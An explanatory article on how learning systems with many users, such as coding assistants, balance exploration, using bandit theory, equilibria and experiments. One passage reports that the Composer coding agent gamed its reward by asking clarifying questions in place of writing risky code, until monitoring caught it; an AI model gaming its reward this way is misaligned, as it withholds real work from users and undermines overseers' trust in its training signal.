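# Aligning a learning system that serves many users: the best joint outcome and the guarantee for each user

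## What a learning system with many users is aiming at

A learning system with many users is software that its provider improves with data from the people who use it. Examples include music and video recommenders, web search engines and, more recently, AI coding assistants. What the system learns from one user changes what it offers the others, so each user's benefit depends on how many others use it and what it tries out on them. Researchers in machine learning and economics study which way of learning serves such a group best, and whether self-interested users and providers will arrive at it. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab (2022), in *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces*, measure the *alignment* of a market of such systems by the benefit its users end up with.

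### A coding assistant that learns from its users

Cursor is a code editor whose built-in assistant, Tab, predicts the programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. (Cursor was renamed Grok Build in November 2026; see Bonifacic (2026), *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.) The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion, or ignores it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trains Tab on these responses. In its simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward of a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive exactly when p is above 25%. A system that maximises this reward will therefore show nothing whenever it estimates that p is below 25%.

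During training, the model varies its suggestions at random, and those that earn a high reward become more likely. The method needs data from the current version of the model, so the company releases new versions throughout the day. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day at the time, and releasing a version and collecting data from it took one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. By March 2026 the company was training its coding agent, Composer, in a similar way and could release a new version every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues.

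Other providers have moved in the same direction. GitHub announced in March 2026 that from 24 April it would train its models on the inputs, outputs and code snippets of users on individual plans of its assistant, Copilot, unless they opted out. It said this "will improve model performance for all users". Those who opt out keep full use of the product, so they also benefit from any improvement that other users' data brings. Copilot's inline suggestions alone accounted for 61 billion successful model requests in 90 days, according to Visual Studio Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (2026).

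There is some direct evidence that users gain from one another's data. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model on the code that developers at Tencent Cloud left in place after accepting, correcting or overriding its suggestions. Over five months, the share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The team kept improving its data processing over the same months and mostly trained on a fixed set of 50,000 examples, so this rise does not measure the value of additional users. Two other results are better evidence. When the team gave the model to people outside the company, whose work had not supplied the training data, their acceptance rate rose from about 25% to 37.6%. In an offline test on Python code, the model's scores generally improved as the team raised the number of examples from 30,000 to 200,000.

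### The bandit problem

Tab gets feedback only on what it displays. If a programmer rejects a short suggestion, nobody finds out whether a longer one would have done better. The standard model is the *bandit problem*, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options of unknown value and sees only the reward of the option it chose. The options are called *arms*, after the lever of a slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". Research on such problems goes back to 1933, and *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives a textbook treatment.

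A small invented example illustrates most of the theory. An assistant makes each user one suggestion per round for five rounds. It can suggest a small edit (the *safe arm*), which everyone knows saves one minute on average, or a large edit (the *risky arm*). Large edits are either good for all users or bad for all users, and the chance that they are good is one in four at the start. If they are good, one in five saves ten minutes and the rest save nothing, for an average of two minutes. If they are bad, they never save any time. Jagadeesan and colleagues' running example has the same structure, but the random noise in its rewards has a different distribution.

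The *belief* is the current probability that the risky arm is the good kind, given all data so far. It changes according to Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose the assistant tries one large edit and it saves nothing. A good arm would produce that result with probability 0.8 and a bad arm with probability 1, so the belief falls from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.8 / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75), or about 0.21. Ten failures in a row would lower it to about 0.03. A single success raises it to 1, because a bad arm never succeeds.

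An algorithm for this problem is a rule for choosing an arm based on the belief. The *greedy* algorithm always picks the arm with the higher expected immediate reward. In the example, it starts with small edits because a large edit has an expected reward of only 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 minutes. Small edits give no information about large ones, so a greedy system left to itself offers small edits for all five rounds and never learns whether large ones are better. *Thompson sampling*, another common algorithm, picks the risky arm with a probability equal to the belief.

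*Exploration* means choosing an option that currently looks worse in order to learn about it. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) points out that exploration may be essential for improving a provider's service later but can make the service worse now. In the example, a provider might use a *test-first algorithm*, which offers every user a large edit in round one, keeps offering large edits if any of them succeeds, and otherwise goes back to small ones for good. Each user loses half a minute in the first round, and whether the test is worth that time depends on how many users take part.

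In the model, the reward that the system observes is the user's actual benefit. In deployed systems, the observed reward only approximates that benefit. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that Composer at one point put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because its reward function did not penalise it for code it had not written. The company found the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

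### Rewards, benchmarks and equilibrium

For any algorithm A, let R_A(n) be the expected total reward of one user when n users all use A and the system pools their data. For the greedy algorithm, R_A(n) is 5 minutes however many users there are, because nobody learns anything. For the test-first algorithm, it grows with n. If large edits are good, the chance that at least one of n trials succeeds is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, and after a success each of the remaining four rounds is worth two minutes instead of one. The expected reward is therefore 0.5 + 4 × [1 + 0.25 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)] = 5.5 − 0.8ⁿ.

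| Number of users (n) | Greedy: minutes saved per user | Test-first: minutes saved per user | Better algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.70 | Greedy |
| 2 | 5.00 | 4.86 | Greedy |
| 10 | 5.00 | 5.39 | Test-first |

With these numbers, testing large edits becomes worthwhile at four users. A lone user's single trial is too likely to miss a good arm, but ten users get ten trials in the first round, and each still spends only half a minute.

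The *single-user optimum* is the most a user can get from a system that learns from that user alone, or max over A of R_A(1). The *global optimum* is the most each user can get when all N identical users cooperate on one system, or max over A of R_A(N). If the provider can choose only between the two algorithms above, the single-user optimum is 5.00, and the global optimum is 5.00 with two users and 5.39 with ten. The next section derives the best policies when the provider can choose any cutoff, the level of belief at which to stop exploring.

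Whether testing first is worthwhile also depends on how much users care about the future. A *discount factor* β between 0 and 1 gives each round β times the weight of the round before. With β = 1, the ten users gain about 0.89 minutes from the last four rounds under the test-first algorithm, more than the half-minute they give up in the first. With β = 0.5, that later gain shrinks to about 0.21 minutes, and testing first is no longer worthwhile, even with ten users. Users who care only about the current round are *myopic*. In a model where everyone starts at the same time, such as that of Jagadeesan and colleagues, myopic users get nothing from pooling because the data arrives after the only round they care about. For them, the single-user optimum and the global optimum are the same.

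Much of the bandit literature measures *regret* instead, which is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. In the example, someone who knew from the start which kind of edit was better would save 6.25 minutes on average. The greedy algorithm therefore has an expected regret of 1.25 minutes per user, and the test-first algorithm has 0.86 with ten users but 1.55 with one. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) calls regret averaged over the initial belief *Bayesian regret*. This measure gives all rounds equal weight, so ten users who discount heavily may prefer the greedy algorithm even though its regret is higher.

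So far the users have had no choice to make. When they do, we can analyze their choices using the idea of a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing only its own. Suppose two providers keep separate data, one running the greedy algorithm and the other the test-first algorithm, and ten users each pick a provider at the start and stay there. If all ten pick the test-first provider, each gets 5.39 minutes, and a user who alone picked the greedy provider would get 5.00. If all ten pick the greedy provider, each gets 5.00, and a user who alone picked the test-first provider would get 4.70. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, although every user prefers the one with testing.

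Jagadeesan and colleagues handle this ambiguity by defining the *user quality level* as the reward of the worst-off user in the worst user equilibrium, given the providers' algorithms. For the pair of providers just described, it is 5.00. The providers are also players in the model. They commit to algorithms before the users choose, and each tries to attract as many users as it can. The user quality level at an equilibrium between the providers is then the natural number to compare with the single-user optimum and the global optimum.

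### How users compete

It is possible to speak of users competing in three quite different senses, and the answers differ accordingly.

Each user may want the others to do the exploring. Suppose the ten users share all their data but each can choose an algorithm. If nine use the test-first algorithm and the tenth uses the greedy one, the tenth gets a small edit in the first round, then switches to large edits if any of the nine has had a success. That user saves 5.87 minutes on average, compared with 5.39 from using the test-first algorithm like the others. If all ten choose the greedy algorithm for this reason, nobody tests anything and each saves 5.00 minutes. Exploring less because others' exploration supplies the information is called *free-riding*. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) describes the same general pattern in medical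 decisions, where people use information from earlier choices and produce information for those who come later.

Competition can also arise when users choose between providers. Aridor and colleagues observe that users are at once customers, sources of data, and self-interested parties who choose among platforms. When a user leaves for a rival, the users who stay lose the benefit of that user's future data, and the rival's users gain it. Economists call this an *externality*, a gain or loss that one party's presence or choice causes to another. A provider that explores a great deal may lose users before the exploration produces benefits, and then has less data to learn from.

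Finally, users may want the same scarce thing. A recommender that has learned which vacant flat in a city is the best value can help only one tenant get it. More data makes the recommendation more accurate but doesn't remove the conflict between tenants.

Users can have identical preferences and still free-ride or face a choice among rival providers. Every user in the example would pick the same kind of edit if its value were known, and they disagree, if at all, about who should do the testing. Scarcity is different, because even people with the same taste in flats disagree about who should get the best one.

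Real users have different preferences. Steenhoek and Abdullaev (2026), in *Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness*, report that some programmers wanted fewer suggestions from Copilot while others wanted it to do more, and that no single default could satisfy everyone. Their team trained one model with three settings. Assuming identical preferences is therefore a simplification, but it is useful because any conflict that remains must come from scarcity or from the way people learn from each other.

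Suppose ten identical users don't have to compete for anything scarce. Can they reach the global optimum when each user, or each provider competing for them, chooses independently? If they don't, is each user still guaranteed at least the single-user optimum, or can the presence of others leave someone worse off than they would be alone?

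## The best policy for one user and for all users together

The global optimum is what each user gets when a planner chooses for all N users to maximize their average reward. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, extended the problem of choosing between a safe and a risky arm from one user to many. They noted that information then becomes a public good, because each user can learn from the others' trials. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2021), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, give the planner's solution for any N. Setting N = 1 in their formulas gives the single-user optimum, so the two optima are easy to compare.

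### The planner's problem

Time is continuous in this model. The safe arm gives a reward of s per unit of time. The risky arm gives an average reward of m₁ per unit of time if it is good and m₀ if it is bad, with m₀ < s < m₁. If users believe the risky arm is good with probability p, its expected reward is m(p) = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀, so a user gives up c(p) = s − m(p) per unit of time while trying it. Users discount the future at rate r, so a reward t units of time from now counts for e^(−rt) of its value. All users see each other's rewards, so they have the same belief. Values in the model are averages per unit of time, and dividing them by r gives the total reward R_A(n).

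Let v(p) be the highest average reward per user that the planner can achieve from belief p, and let K be the number of users on the risky arm. Then

v(p) = s + max over K of K × [b(p, v) − c(p)/N],

where b(p, v) is the value to each user of what one user's trial reveals. Only one user pays for a trial, so it costs the average user c(p)/N. All N users learn from it, so the average user gets the full benefit b. A lone user explores when b exceeds c(p), whereas a planner with ten users explores when b exceeds a tenth of c(p).

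The term in brackets does not depend on K, so the planner puts either everyone on the risky arm or no one. This result depends on continuous time. Keller and Rady (2020), in *Undiscounted Bandit Games*, point out that in a model with rounds, the chance of a success in a round is not proportional to the number of users who try. For example, if the five-round coding assistant tests large edits only in the first round, the best number of testers among ten users is seven. Picking the seven by lot gives each user an expected 5.44 minutes, compared with 5.39 when all ten test, because the extra three trials mostly repeat what the other seven show.

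### The cutoff and the value

In continuous time, all N users explore while the belief is above a cutoff p*_N, and all use the safe arm once it has fallen that far. The cutoff is

p*_N = μ_N(s − m₀) / [(μ_N + 1)(m₁ − s) + μ_N(s − m₀)],

where μ_N is the positive solution of

(ρ/2)·μ(μ + 1) + (λ₁ − λ₀)·μ + λ₀(λ₀/λ₁)^μ − λ₀ = r/N.

The left-hand side describes how fast the risky arm's rewards reveal its type. Part of the reward may arrive as a steady flow with random noise (Brownian motion). If the flow averages α₁ for a good arm and α₀ for a bad one, and the noise has size σ, then ρ = (α₁ − α₀)²/σ² is the signal-to-noise ratio. The rest may arrive in lump sums, at a rate of λ₁ per unit of time from a good arm and λ₀ from a bad one.

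The best joint policy depends on the number of users, N, only through r/N. Ten users should therefore be exactly as persistent as one user with a tenth of their discount rate, because together they learn in one day what that user learns in ten days. As N grows, μ_N and the cutoff both fall towards zero.

For beliefs above the cutoff, the value per user is

V_N(p) = m(p) + c(p*_N) × u(p; μ_N) / u(p*_N; μ_N), with u(p; μ) = (1 − p) × ((1 − p)/p)^μ.

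At or below the cutoff, the optimal reward is s. The term m(p) is what a user would get by staying on the risky arm forever, and the other term is the value of being able to give up on that arm. In *Bandit Problems with Lévy Processes*, Cohen and Solan (2014) show that a lone user's optimal reward splits into these two terms under a broad class of reward processes. They also find that the cutoff is higher when users discount more or when the rewards are less informative.

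The derivation is short when all the information comes from the steady flow. In that case b(p, v) = (ρ/2r)·p²(1 − p)²·v″(p). The factor ρp²(1 − p)² measures how much one user's trial moves the belief, and the second derivative v″ measures how much such movements are worth. Substituting b into the planner's equation with K = N gives

v(p) − m(p) = (ρN/2r)·p²(1 − p)²·v″(p).

The function u satisfies p²(1 − p)²·u″ = μ(μ + 1)·u, so m(p) plus any multiple of u solves this equation if μ(μ + 1) = 2r/(ρN). To complete the solution, v must equal s and have zero slope at the cutoff.

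The same formulas give the best cutoff for the coding assistant. A discount rate of 0.2 per round gives the whole future the same weight as five undiscounted rounds. Good large edits save ten minutes at a rate of 0.2 per round and bad ones never do, so λ₁ = 0.2, λ₀ = 0 and ρ = 0. The equation for μ_N then reduces to μ_N = 1/N, and the cutoff is 1/(N + 2). A lone user's cutoff is 1/3, which is above the initial belief of 1/4, so that user never tries a large edit.

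Ten users have a cutoff of 1/12. They give up after a total of about 6.5 rounds of use without a success, so each tests for at most about two-thirds of a round. Each saves 5.49 minutes on average, compared with 5.00 alone. A hundred users give up after a total of about 17.6 rounds without a success, which is less than a fifth of a round each, and each saves an average of 6.08 of the 6.25 minutes that full information would save them.

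### An example with noisy rewards

Now let the risky arm yield a noisy flow of reward that averages 1 if the arm is good and 0 if it is bad. The safe arm yields 1/2, the initial belief is 1/2, and both ρ and r are 1. Then μ(μ + 1) = 2/N, and the cutoff simplifies to μ_N/(2μ_N + 1). A user who knew the arm's type from the start would get 0.75 on average, and one who could never learn anything would get 0.5.

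| Users (N) | Cutoff | Value per user | Share of the possible gain | Chance of giving up on a good arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.563 | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.127 | 0.654 | 61% | 15% |
| 100 | 0.019 | 0.727 | 91% | 2% |

The last column follows from the fact that the expected value of a Bayesian belief stays the same as evidence arrives. A lone user's belief that the arm is good starts at 1/2 and ends either at 1/3, where the user stops, or near 1. To average 1/2, it must end at 1/3 three-quarters of the time. The arm is good in a third of those cases, or a quarter of all cases. Since the arm is good in half of all cases, a lone user who acts optimally abandons it in half the cases where it is good, because learning more would sacrifice too much reward.

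Sharing data helps users learn faster and makes it worthwhile to experiment for longer. Hörner and colleagues' value formula also works for cutoffs that are not optimal, so we can separate the two effects. If ten users pool their data but keep the lone user's cutoff of 1/3, each gets 0.611. Lowering the cutoff to 0.127 raises this to 0.654, so the change of policy accounts for almost half of the total gain. With 100 users, the old cutoff gives 0.623 and the new one 0.727. The old cutoff can never give more than 0.625, however many users there are, because users still abandon half of the good arms, although they do so sooner.

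The two policies differ when the belief is between 0.127 and 0.333. At a belief of 0.25, for example, a lone user should take the safe arm and get 0.5, while ten users should all explore and get 0.528 each.

Brânzei and Peres (2019), in *Multiplayer Bandit Learning, from Competition to Cooperation*, obtain a similar result for two users in a model with rounds, where each sees the other's choices but not the other's rewards. They find how valuable the safe arm must be to make exploration pointless. This threshold is higher for two users who maximise their combined reward than for a lone user, but still below the highest reward the risky arm could have, so in some cases cooperating users should not explore at all.

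### The same comparison in terms of regret

Regret gives a rougher estimate that does not require solving for a cutoff. For many good algorithms, total regret after n samples grows roughly as √n, so a lone user who makes T choices has a regret of about √T. If N users share their data for T rounds, they produce NT samples and have a total regret of about √(NT), or √(T/N) per user. With T = 10,000, a lone user has a regret of about 100, while a hundred users who share data have a total regret of about 1,000, or 10 each.

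Two features of the problem, both used in *Remote Contextual Bandits* (2022), justify the calculation: N users acting in parallel are equivalent to a single learner who makes N choices before each update, and by symmetry each user bears 1/N of the total. The wait between updates is a disadvantage because all N users choose without any data in the first round. The estimate therefore works best when T is large compared with N.

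Jagadeesan and colleagues use the same square-root rule in an informal argument that the gap between the two optima can be large. They write the regret as √T for one user and √(NT) for N users, but √(NT) is the whole group's regret and must be divided by N to give the average per user. If √(NT) were each user's own regret, every user in the example would lose 1,000 instead of 10, and each would lose more as the number of users grew. Their theorems do not depend on this argument.

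Barnea, Lancewicki and Mansour (2024), in *Individual Regret in Cooperative Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove a more exact version for users who pass messages along a network. Each user tries the remaining arms in turn, drops an arm once the data shows it is worse than another, and tells their neighbours. With A arms, each user's regret is at most on the order of √(AT·log T/N) + A² + A√(log T). The first term matches the simple estimate, apart from the number of arms and the logarithm, while the other two do not shrink as users join.

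A remainder of this kind is unavoidable when information spreads slowly through the network. Barnea and colleagues consider users arranged in a line, where one of A arms gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. Information moves one neighbour per round, so after τ rounds a user has heard of only about τ² trials. The user therefore needs at least about √A rounds to have a good chance of learning which arm gives the reward, even if the line is endless.

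The rewards must also come from fixed distributions. If they can change arbitrarily from round to round, regret of order √T remains no matter how many users cooperate. Even a learner that saw the reward of every arm in every round could not avoid it.

The 1/√N rate also holds in reinforcement learning, where an action affects which situation the user faces next. *Concurrent Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States via Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves this for N identical agents that share their data. With many possible actions, sharing data is not enough, because agents that apply the same fixed rule to the same data all try the same thing. The paper's algorithm adds random noise to the recorded rewards to vary what the agents try.

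Keller and Rady connect regret to the cutoff model. When users do not discount, the planner's objective is to minimise total expected regret. But any positive cutoff then leaves some chance that users abandon a good arm forever, which makes the loss infinite. Keller and Rady therefore assume that users also receive a little free information from outside, which eventually reveals the arm's type whatever the users do.

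### Users who care only about the present

Fully myopic users gain nothing from pooling in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, because the algorithm picks their first arm before it has seen anyone's reward. R_A(1) therefore equals R_A(N) for every algorithm A, and the gap between the two optima is zero.

In continuous time there is no first round, so the gap closes gradually as r grows. In the example with noisy rewards, ten users get 0.091 more per unit of time than a lone user when r = 1, 0.042 more when r = 10, and 0.014 more when r = 100. Both cutoffs rise towards 1/2, the belief at which the two arms have the same expected immediate reward and above which the greedy algorithm uses the risky arm. Only r/N matters, so a large enough group can make up for any given degree of impatience. For example, 100 users with r = 10 do as well as ten users with r = 1. In a model with rounds, no group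 is large enough to make up for fully myopic users.

Very patient users also gain less per unit of time. With r = 0.1 the difference is 0.073, because a patient lone user will explore long enough to learn most of what there is to know. Their total gain, found by dividing by r, is still larger, at about 0.73 compared with 0.09 when r = 1.

### What the result assumes

These formulas hold only if the risky arm is good for everyone or bad for everyone. If large edits suited some programmers and not others, one programmer's trial would give less information about what is best for the rest. Keller and Rady note that information from different users then can no longer simply be added together. The same problem arises if users differ in how their rewards are distributed, or if each has several risky arms.

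The random part of each user's reward must also be independent of the others'. If one server fault makes ten large edits fail on the same afternoon, the planner should lower the belief less than it would after ten independent failures.

One user's choice must not reduce what another gets from the same arm, which rules out scarce things such as the vacant flat.

The planner must also be able to decide for everyone, because users who choose for themselves have a reason to free-ride.

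## Why users explore too little, and when they can sustain the joint optimum

Here each of the N users chooses their own arm at every moment, while still seeing what everyone else chooses and earns. Bolton and Harris introduced this game with Brownian noise in the rewards. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) studies a simpler version in which one success proves that the risky arm is good. The coding assistant fits the simpler version, because bad large edits never save any time. In both versions, users affect one another only through the information they produce.

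### One user's decision

Most of this literature looks for Markov equilibria, in which actions depend only on the current belief and not on who did what before. Suppose K other users are on the risky arm when the belief is p. The value v of the remaining user then satisfies

v(p) = s + K × b(p, v) + max over k of k × [b(p, v) − c(p)],

where k is 1 if this user takes the risky arm and 0 if they take the safe one. As before, b is what the information from one trial is worth to a user, and c(p) is the reward that the person making the trial gives up. The user gets K × b from the others' trials for free. For their own trial they pay the full c(p) and count only their own benefit, so they explore only if b exceeds c(p). The planner would have them explore whenever b exceeds c(p)/N.

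In the earlier example with noisy rewards, suppose ten users follow the joint optimum and the belief has fallen to 0.25. The safe arm yields 0.5 and the risky arm 0.25 on average, so a user who tries the risky arm gives up 0.25 per unit of time. The information from that trial is worth 0.028 to each of the ten users, or 0.28 in total, so the group gains but the user who makes the trial loses. Each user would rather take the safe arm and let the other nine keep trying the risky one. Hörner and colleagues show that, for this reason, no Markov equilibrium reaches the joint optimum.

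A user who is indifferent between the arms has b = c(p), so v(p) = s + K × c(p). Users explore if their value is above this level and take the safe arm if it is below. The level rises with K, so each user becomes less willing to explore as others explore more. The conflict disappears once the belief is high enough that the risky arm has the higher immediate reward, because everyone then wants to use it.

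### The encouragement effect

Bolton and Harris also found an *encouragement effect*, which works in the opposite direction. If a user's trial goes well, the others become more optimistic and explore more, and the user then learns from them. Each user therefore has a reason to explore now, to get that extra information sooner. This can keep users exploring even when they are pessimistic enough that a lone user would have stopped.

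Keller and Rady (2010), in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, identify two conditions for the encouragement effect. Exploring beyond the lone user's cutoff must make the others more likely to return to the risky arm, and what they then do must still be useful to the user who explored. Both conditions hold when a bad arm also succeeds occasionally, so that a single success makes it more likely that the arm is good but doesn't prove it. Keller and Rady prove that in this case every Markov equilibrium has an encouragement effect.

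If a success is proof, the others' later trials add no information, and the effect vanishes. If users switch between the arms only a finite number of times, somebody must then be the last to explore, and that person is in the same position as a lone user. The coding assistant starts below the lone user's cutoff, so nobody tries a large edit, and ten programmers save 5.00 minutes each instead of 5.49.

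Encouragement also depends on impatience. In *Undiscounted Bandit Games*, Keller and Rady find that users who do not discount the future still free-ride but no longer encourage one another.

### An equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike

In these models, users can split their time between the two arms. There is then exactly one Markov equilibrium in which all users follow the same rule. They all take the risky arm at high beliefs and the safe arm at low ones, and in between they divide their time so that each is indifferent. If each spends a fraction k of their time on the risky arm, the indifference condition becomes v(p) = s + (N − 1) × k × c(p), so

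k(p) = [v(p) − s] / [(N − 1) × c(p)].

In the example with noisy rewards, this condition and the formula for b determine the equilibrium for ten users. The users stop exploring at a belief of 0.303 and explore at full intensity only above 0.490. The table compares this equilibrium with the values from the previous section, all at an initial belief of 1/2.

| Arrangement | Exploration stops at | Value per user |
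|---|---|---|
| One user alone | 0.333 | 0.563 |
| Ten users, symmetric Markov equilibrium | 0.303 | 0.599 |
| Ten users, all keeping the lone user's cutoff | 0.333 | 0.611 |
| Ten users, joint optimum | 0.127 | 0.654 |

The equilibrium gives users about 40% of what they could gain by cooperating. Part of the loss comes from stopping too early, at a belief of 0.303 instead of 0.127. The rest comes from exploring too little before that. At a belief of 0.4, a lone user would spend all their time on the risky arm, whereas each of the ten users spends 3.5% of their time on it. Together they explore about a third as much as a lone user would. Each is still slightly better off than a lone user at that belief (0.531 compared with 0.513), because each gives up so little reward to explore.

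Encouragement lowers the stopping belief from 0.333 to 0.303, but users gain less from this than they lose by exploring at partial intensity. They would do better if everyone followed the lone user's rule while sharing data. In Keller and Rady's model, where a bad arm occasionally succeeds, exploration slows so much near the stopping belief that users do not reach it in finite time.

Hörner and colleagues give an example with five users, in which most of the information comes from lump-sum rewards and a little from a steady flow. The safe arm yields 1, and the risky arm averages 1.6 if it is good and 0.3 if it is bad. They report that the planner stops exploring at a belief of 0.27, the users in the symmetric equilibrium at 0.40, and a lone user at 0.45. Users in the equilibrium explore at full intensity only above 0.53. With these parameters, however, the cutoff formula gives 0.23 for the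 planner and 0.41 for the lone user. The published values of 0.27 and 0.45 fit a good arm that averages 1.5, not 1.6. With the corrected cutoffs, encouragement lowers the stopping belief by only about 0.01, and the gap between the equilibrium and the joint optimum is wider than in the published figures.

### Taking turns

Users can do better than in the symmetric equilibrium, while still using Markov strategies, by taking turns exploring. At a given belief, one user explores while another waits, and they swap roles as the belief falls. Keller and colleagues find that such equilibria give a higher total reward than the symmetric one at every belief where the symmetric one has users splitting their time. These equilibria are more efficient when users share the burden of exploring more equally. When a bad arm can also succeed, Keller and Rady show that taking turns can make every user better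 off than in the symmetric equilibrium.

The swapping is necessary because no Markov equilibrium exists in which every user has a simple cutoff. Suppose two users had cutoffs and one of them, the pioneer, had the lower one. Between the two cutoffs, the pioneer would explore alone, and the other user would learn without exploring and so have the higher value. But a user keeps exploring alongside someone else only while the user's own value exceeds s + c(p). As the belief fell, the pioneer's value would reach that level first, so the pioneer would stop first, which contradicts the pioneer having the lower cutoff.

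If users could swap roles infinitely often in a finite time, each contributing less each time, they could produce nearly the efficient amount of information, but too slowly. Hörner and colleagues point out that nothing similar is possible when there is a minimum time between decisions.

### When behaviour can depend on history

Under a Markov rule, users can respond only through the belief when someone stops exploring. Hörner and colleagues drop this restriction. They let users choose an arm at regular intervals, taking into account everything anyone has done so far, and study what happens as the intervals become very short.

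The solution is a scheme with two states. In the *normal* state, all users explore as long as the belief is above a cutoff that is only slightly higher than the planner's. In the *punishment* state, all users take the safe arm unless the belief is very high. If a single user departs from the normal rule, the whole group enters the punishment state at the next interval. If a single user departs from the punishment rule, the punishment continues. If not, a public random draw decides whether the group returns to normal. In each state, all users follow the same rule, including the one who caused the punishment.

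The punishment must be one that users would actually carry out. They will do so when their belief is below the lone user's cutoff, because someone who expects no one else to explore does not want to explore either. Above the cutoff, a user might prefer to explore alone, but the chance of returning to the normal state makes waiting worthwhile.

When the belief is just above the planner's cutoff, each user is choosing between N trials and none, because if one user stops, the others stop too, and that user then has no reason to start again. A user who explores gives up c(p) on one trial and gets the benefit of all N, so exploring is worthwhile if N × b exceeds c(p). This is the planner's condition, b > c(p)/N, multiplied by N.

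Two features of Brownian noise make the threat effective. The belief moves in small steps, so after a short interval it is almost certainly still below the lone user's cutoff, where the group can stop completely. The belief is also about as likely to rise as to fall, so there is always a good chance of good news soon. A user who skips exploration for one interval of length Δ saves an amount proportional to Δ. Hörner and colleagues prove that the user also loses an amount that shrinks no faster than Δ to the power 3/4. If the interval becomes 10,000 times shorter, the saving becomes 10,000 times smaller, but the loss becomes at most about 1,000 times smaller. The loss therefore exceeds the saving when intervals are short enough.

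The users can therefore get as close to the joint optimum as they like whenever the risky arm's steady flow of reward carries some information about its type. In the example with noisy rewards, ten users could reach almost 0.654 each, compared with 0.599 in the symmetric Markov equilibrium.

### When news comes in jumps

The scheme can fail if all the information comes from lump-sum rewards. If the belief is just above the cutoff and no lump sum arrives during the next interval, the belief falls below the cutoff and everyone stops, whether or not somebody skipped their turn. A user therefore loses by skipping only if a lump sum does arrive. The chance of that and the reward the user saves by skipping are both proportional to Δ, so shorter intervals no longer help.

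A lump sum may also raise the belief so far that the user who skipped would be willing to explore alone. The threat to stop exploring then deters skipping much less. Hörner and colleagues show that users can sustain the joint optimum only if one success at the planner's cutoff leaves the belief at or below the lone user's cutoff.

A second five-user example does not meet this condition. Lump sums arrive at a rate of 1 per unit of time from a good arm and 0.2 from a bad one. They are worth 1.5 on average, and the safe arm again yields 1. The planner's cutoff is a belief of 0.270. One success at that belief would raise it to 0.65, well above the lone user's cutoff of 0.455. At best, the users can explore at full intensity down to 0.399. In the symmetric Markov equilibrium, they stop at 0.450. At a belief of 0.450, the best history-dependent equilibrium gives users 52.5% of what they could gain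 by cooperating, while the Markov equilibrium gives them none of that gain.

More users make cooperation easier in this model. The planner's cutoff falls as N rises, so the belief after a success at the cutoff is also lower. With the same rewards, the condition holds for 15 or more users.

If one success is proof, no number of users is enough to sustain the joint optimum. Everyone explores forever after a success, whatever happened before, so users have no punishment to threaten each other with. In the best equilibrium, they stop exploring at the same cutoff as a lone user, and the ten programmers with the coding assistant remain at 5.00 minutes each even if they can keep track of who tested what.

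### The worst equilibrium, and the conditions for the best one

The same scheme can sustain a great deal of exploration or very little, so the joint optimum is at best one of many equilibrium outcomes. But any user can ignore what the others find and behave as if alone, so every equilibrium guarantees each user at least the single-user optimum. Hörner and colleagues show that the worst average reward in equilibrium is exactly this amount as the intervals become short. The argument for the guarantee relies on users choosing their own arms, so it does not automatically extend to users whose provider chooses for them.

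Reaching the joint optimum requires three further conditions. Users must be able to revise their choices often, because even Brownian noise can move the belief a long way over a long interval. They must see each other's choices as well as the results, because otherwise they could not tell that someone had stopped exploring. People who use the same coding assistant usually cannot see each other's choices. Users must also care about the future, since fully myopic users do not respond to threats.

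The proofs do not cover sudden bad news, such as breakdowns that occur more often with a bad arm. Hörner and colleagues expect the joint optimum to be attainable there too. A breakdown makes users more pessimistic, so after one, a user who had skipped their turn would not be tempted to explore alone.

### Laboratory evidence

Theory thus allows anything from the single-user optimum to, in some cases, the joint optimum. Several experiments have examined how people play such games for money.

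Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2009), in *Be My Guinea Pig*, used a game with two players and two periods. In each period, a player could take a safe payment or draw three balls from an urn with an unknown share of red ones, each worth $5. Both players saw the results of any draws before the second period. Each player with a safe payment of $8 had a partner whose safe payment was $4 or $12. Since the draws were worth $7.50 on average, the $4 player should draw in any case and the $12 player should not. The $8 player should therefore free-ride on a $4 partner's draws, but explore when paired with a $12 partner.

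The 52 participants played 20 rounds each and made 2,080 choices in total. In the first period, players with a safe payment of $4 drew from the urn 95% of the time, and those with $12 did so 2% of the time. Players with $8 drew 47% of the time when their partner had $12 and 22% of the time when their partner had $4. They were more willing to explore when their partner was unlikely to do it for them, as free-riding predicts. But they also failed to explore in 53% of the cases where it was in their own interest, and Boyce and colleagues conclude that people undervalue information. Mistakes cost the $8 players very little, which may explain why they made so many. The game also had only two periods, so players could not encourage each other to explore or punish anyone later.

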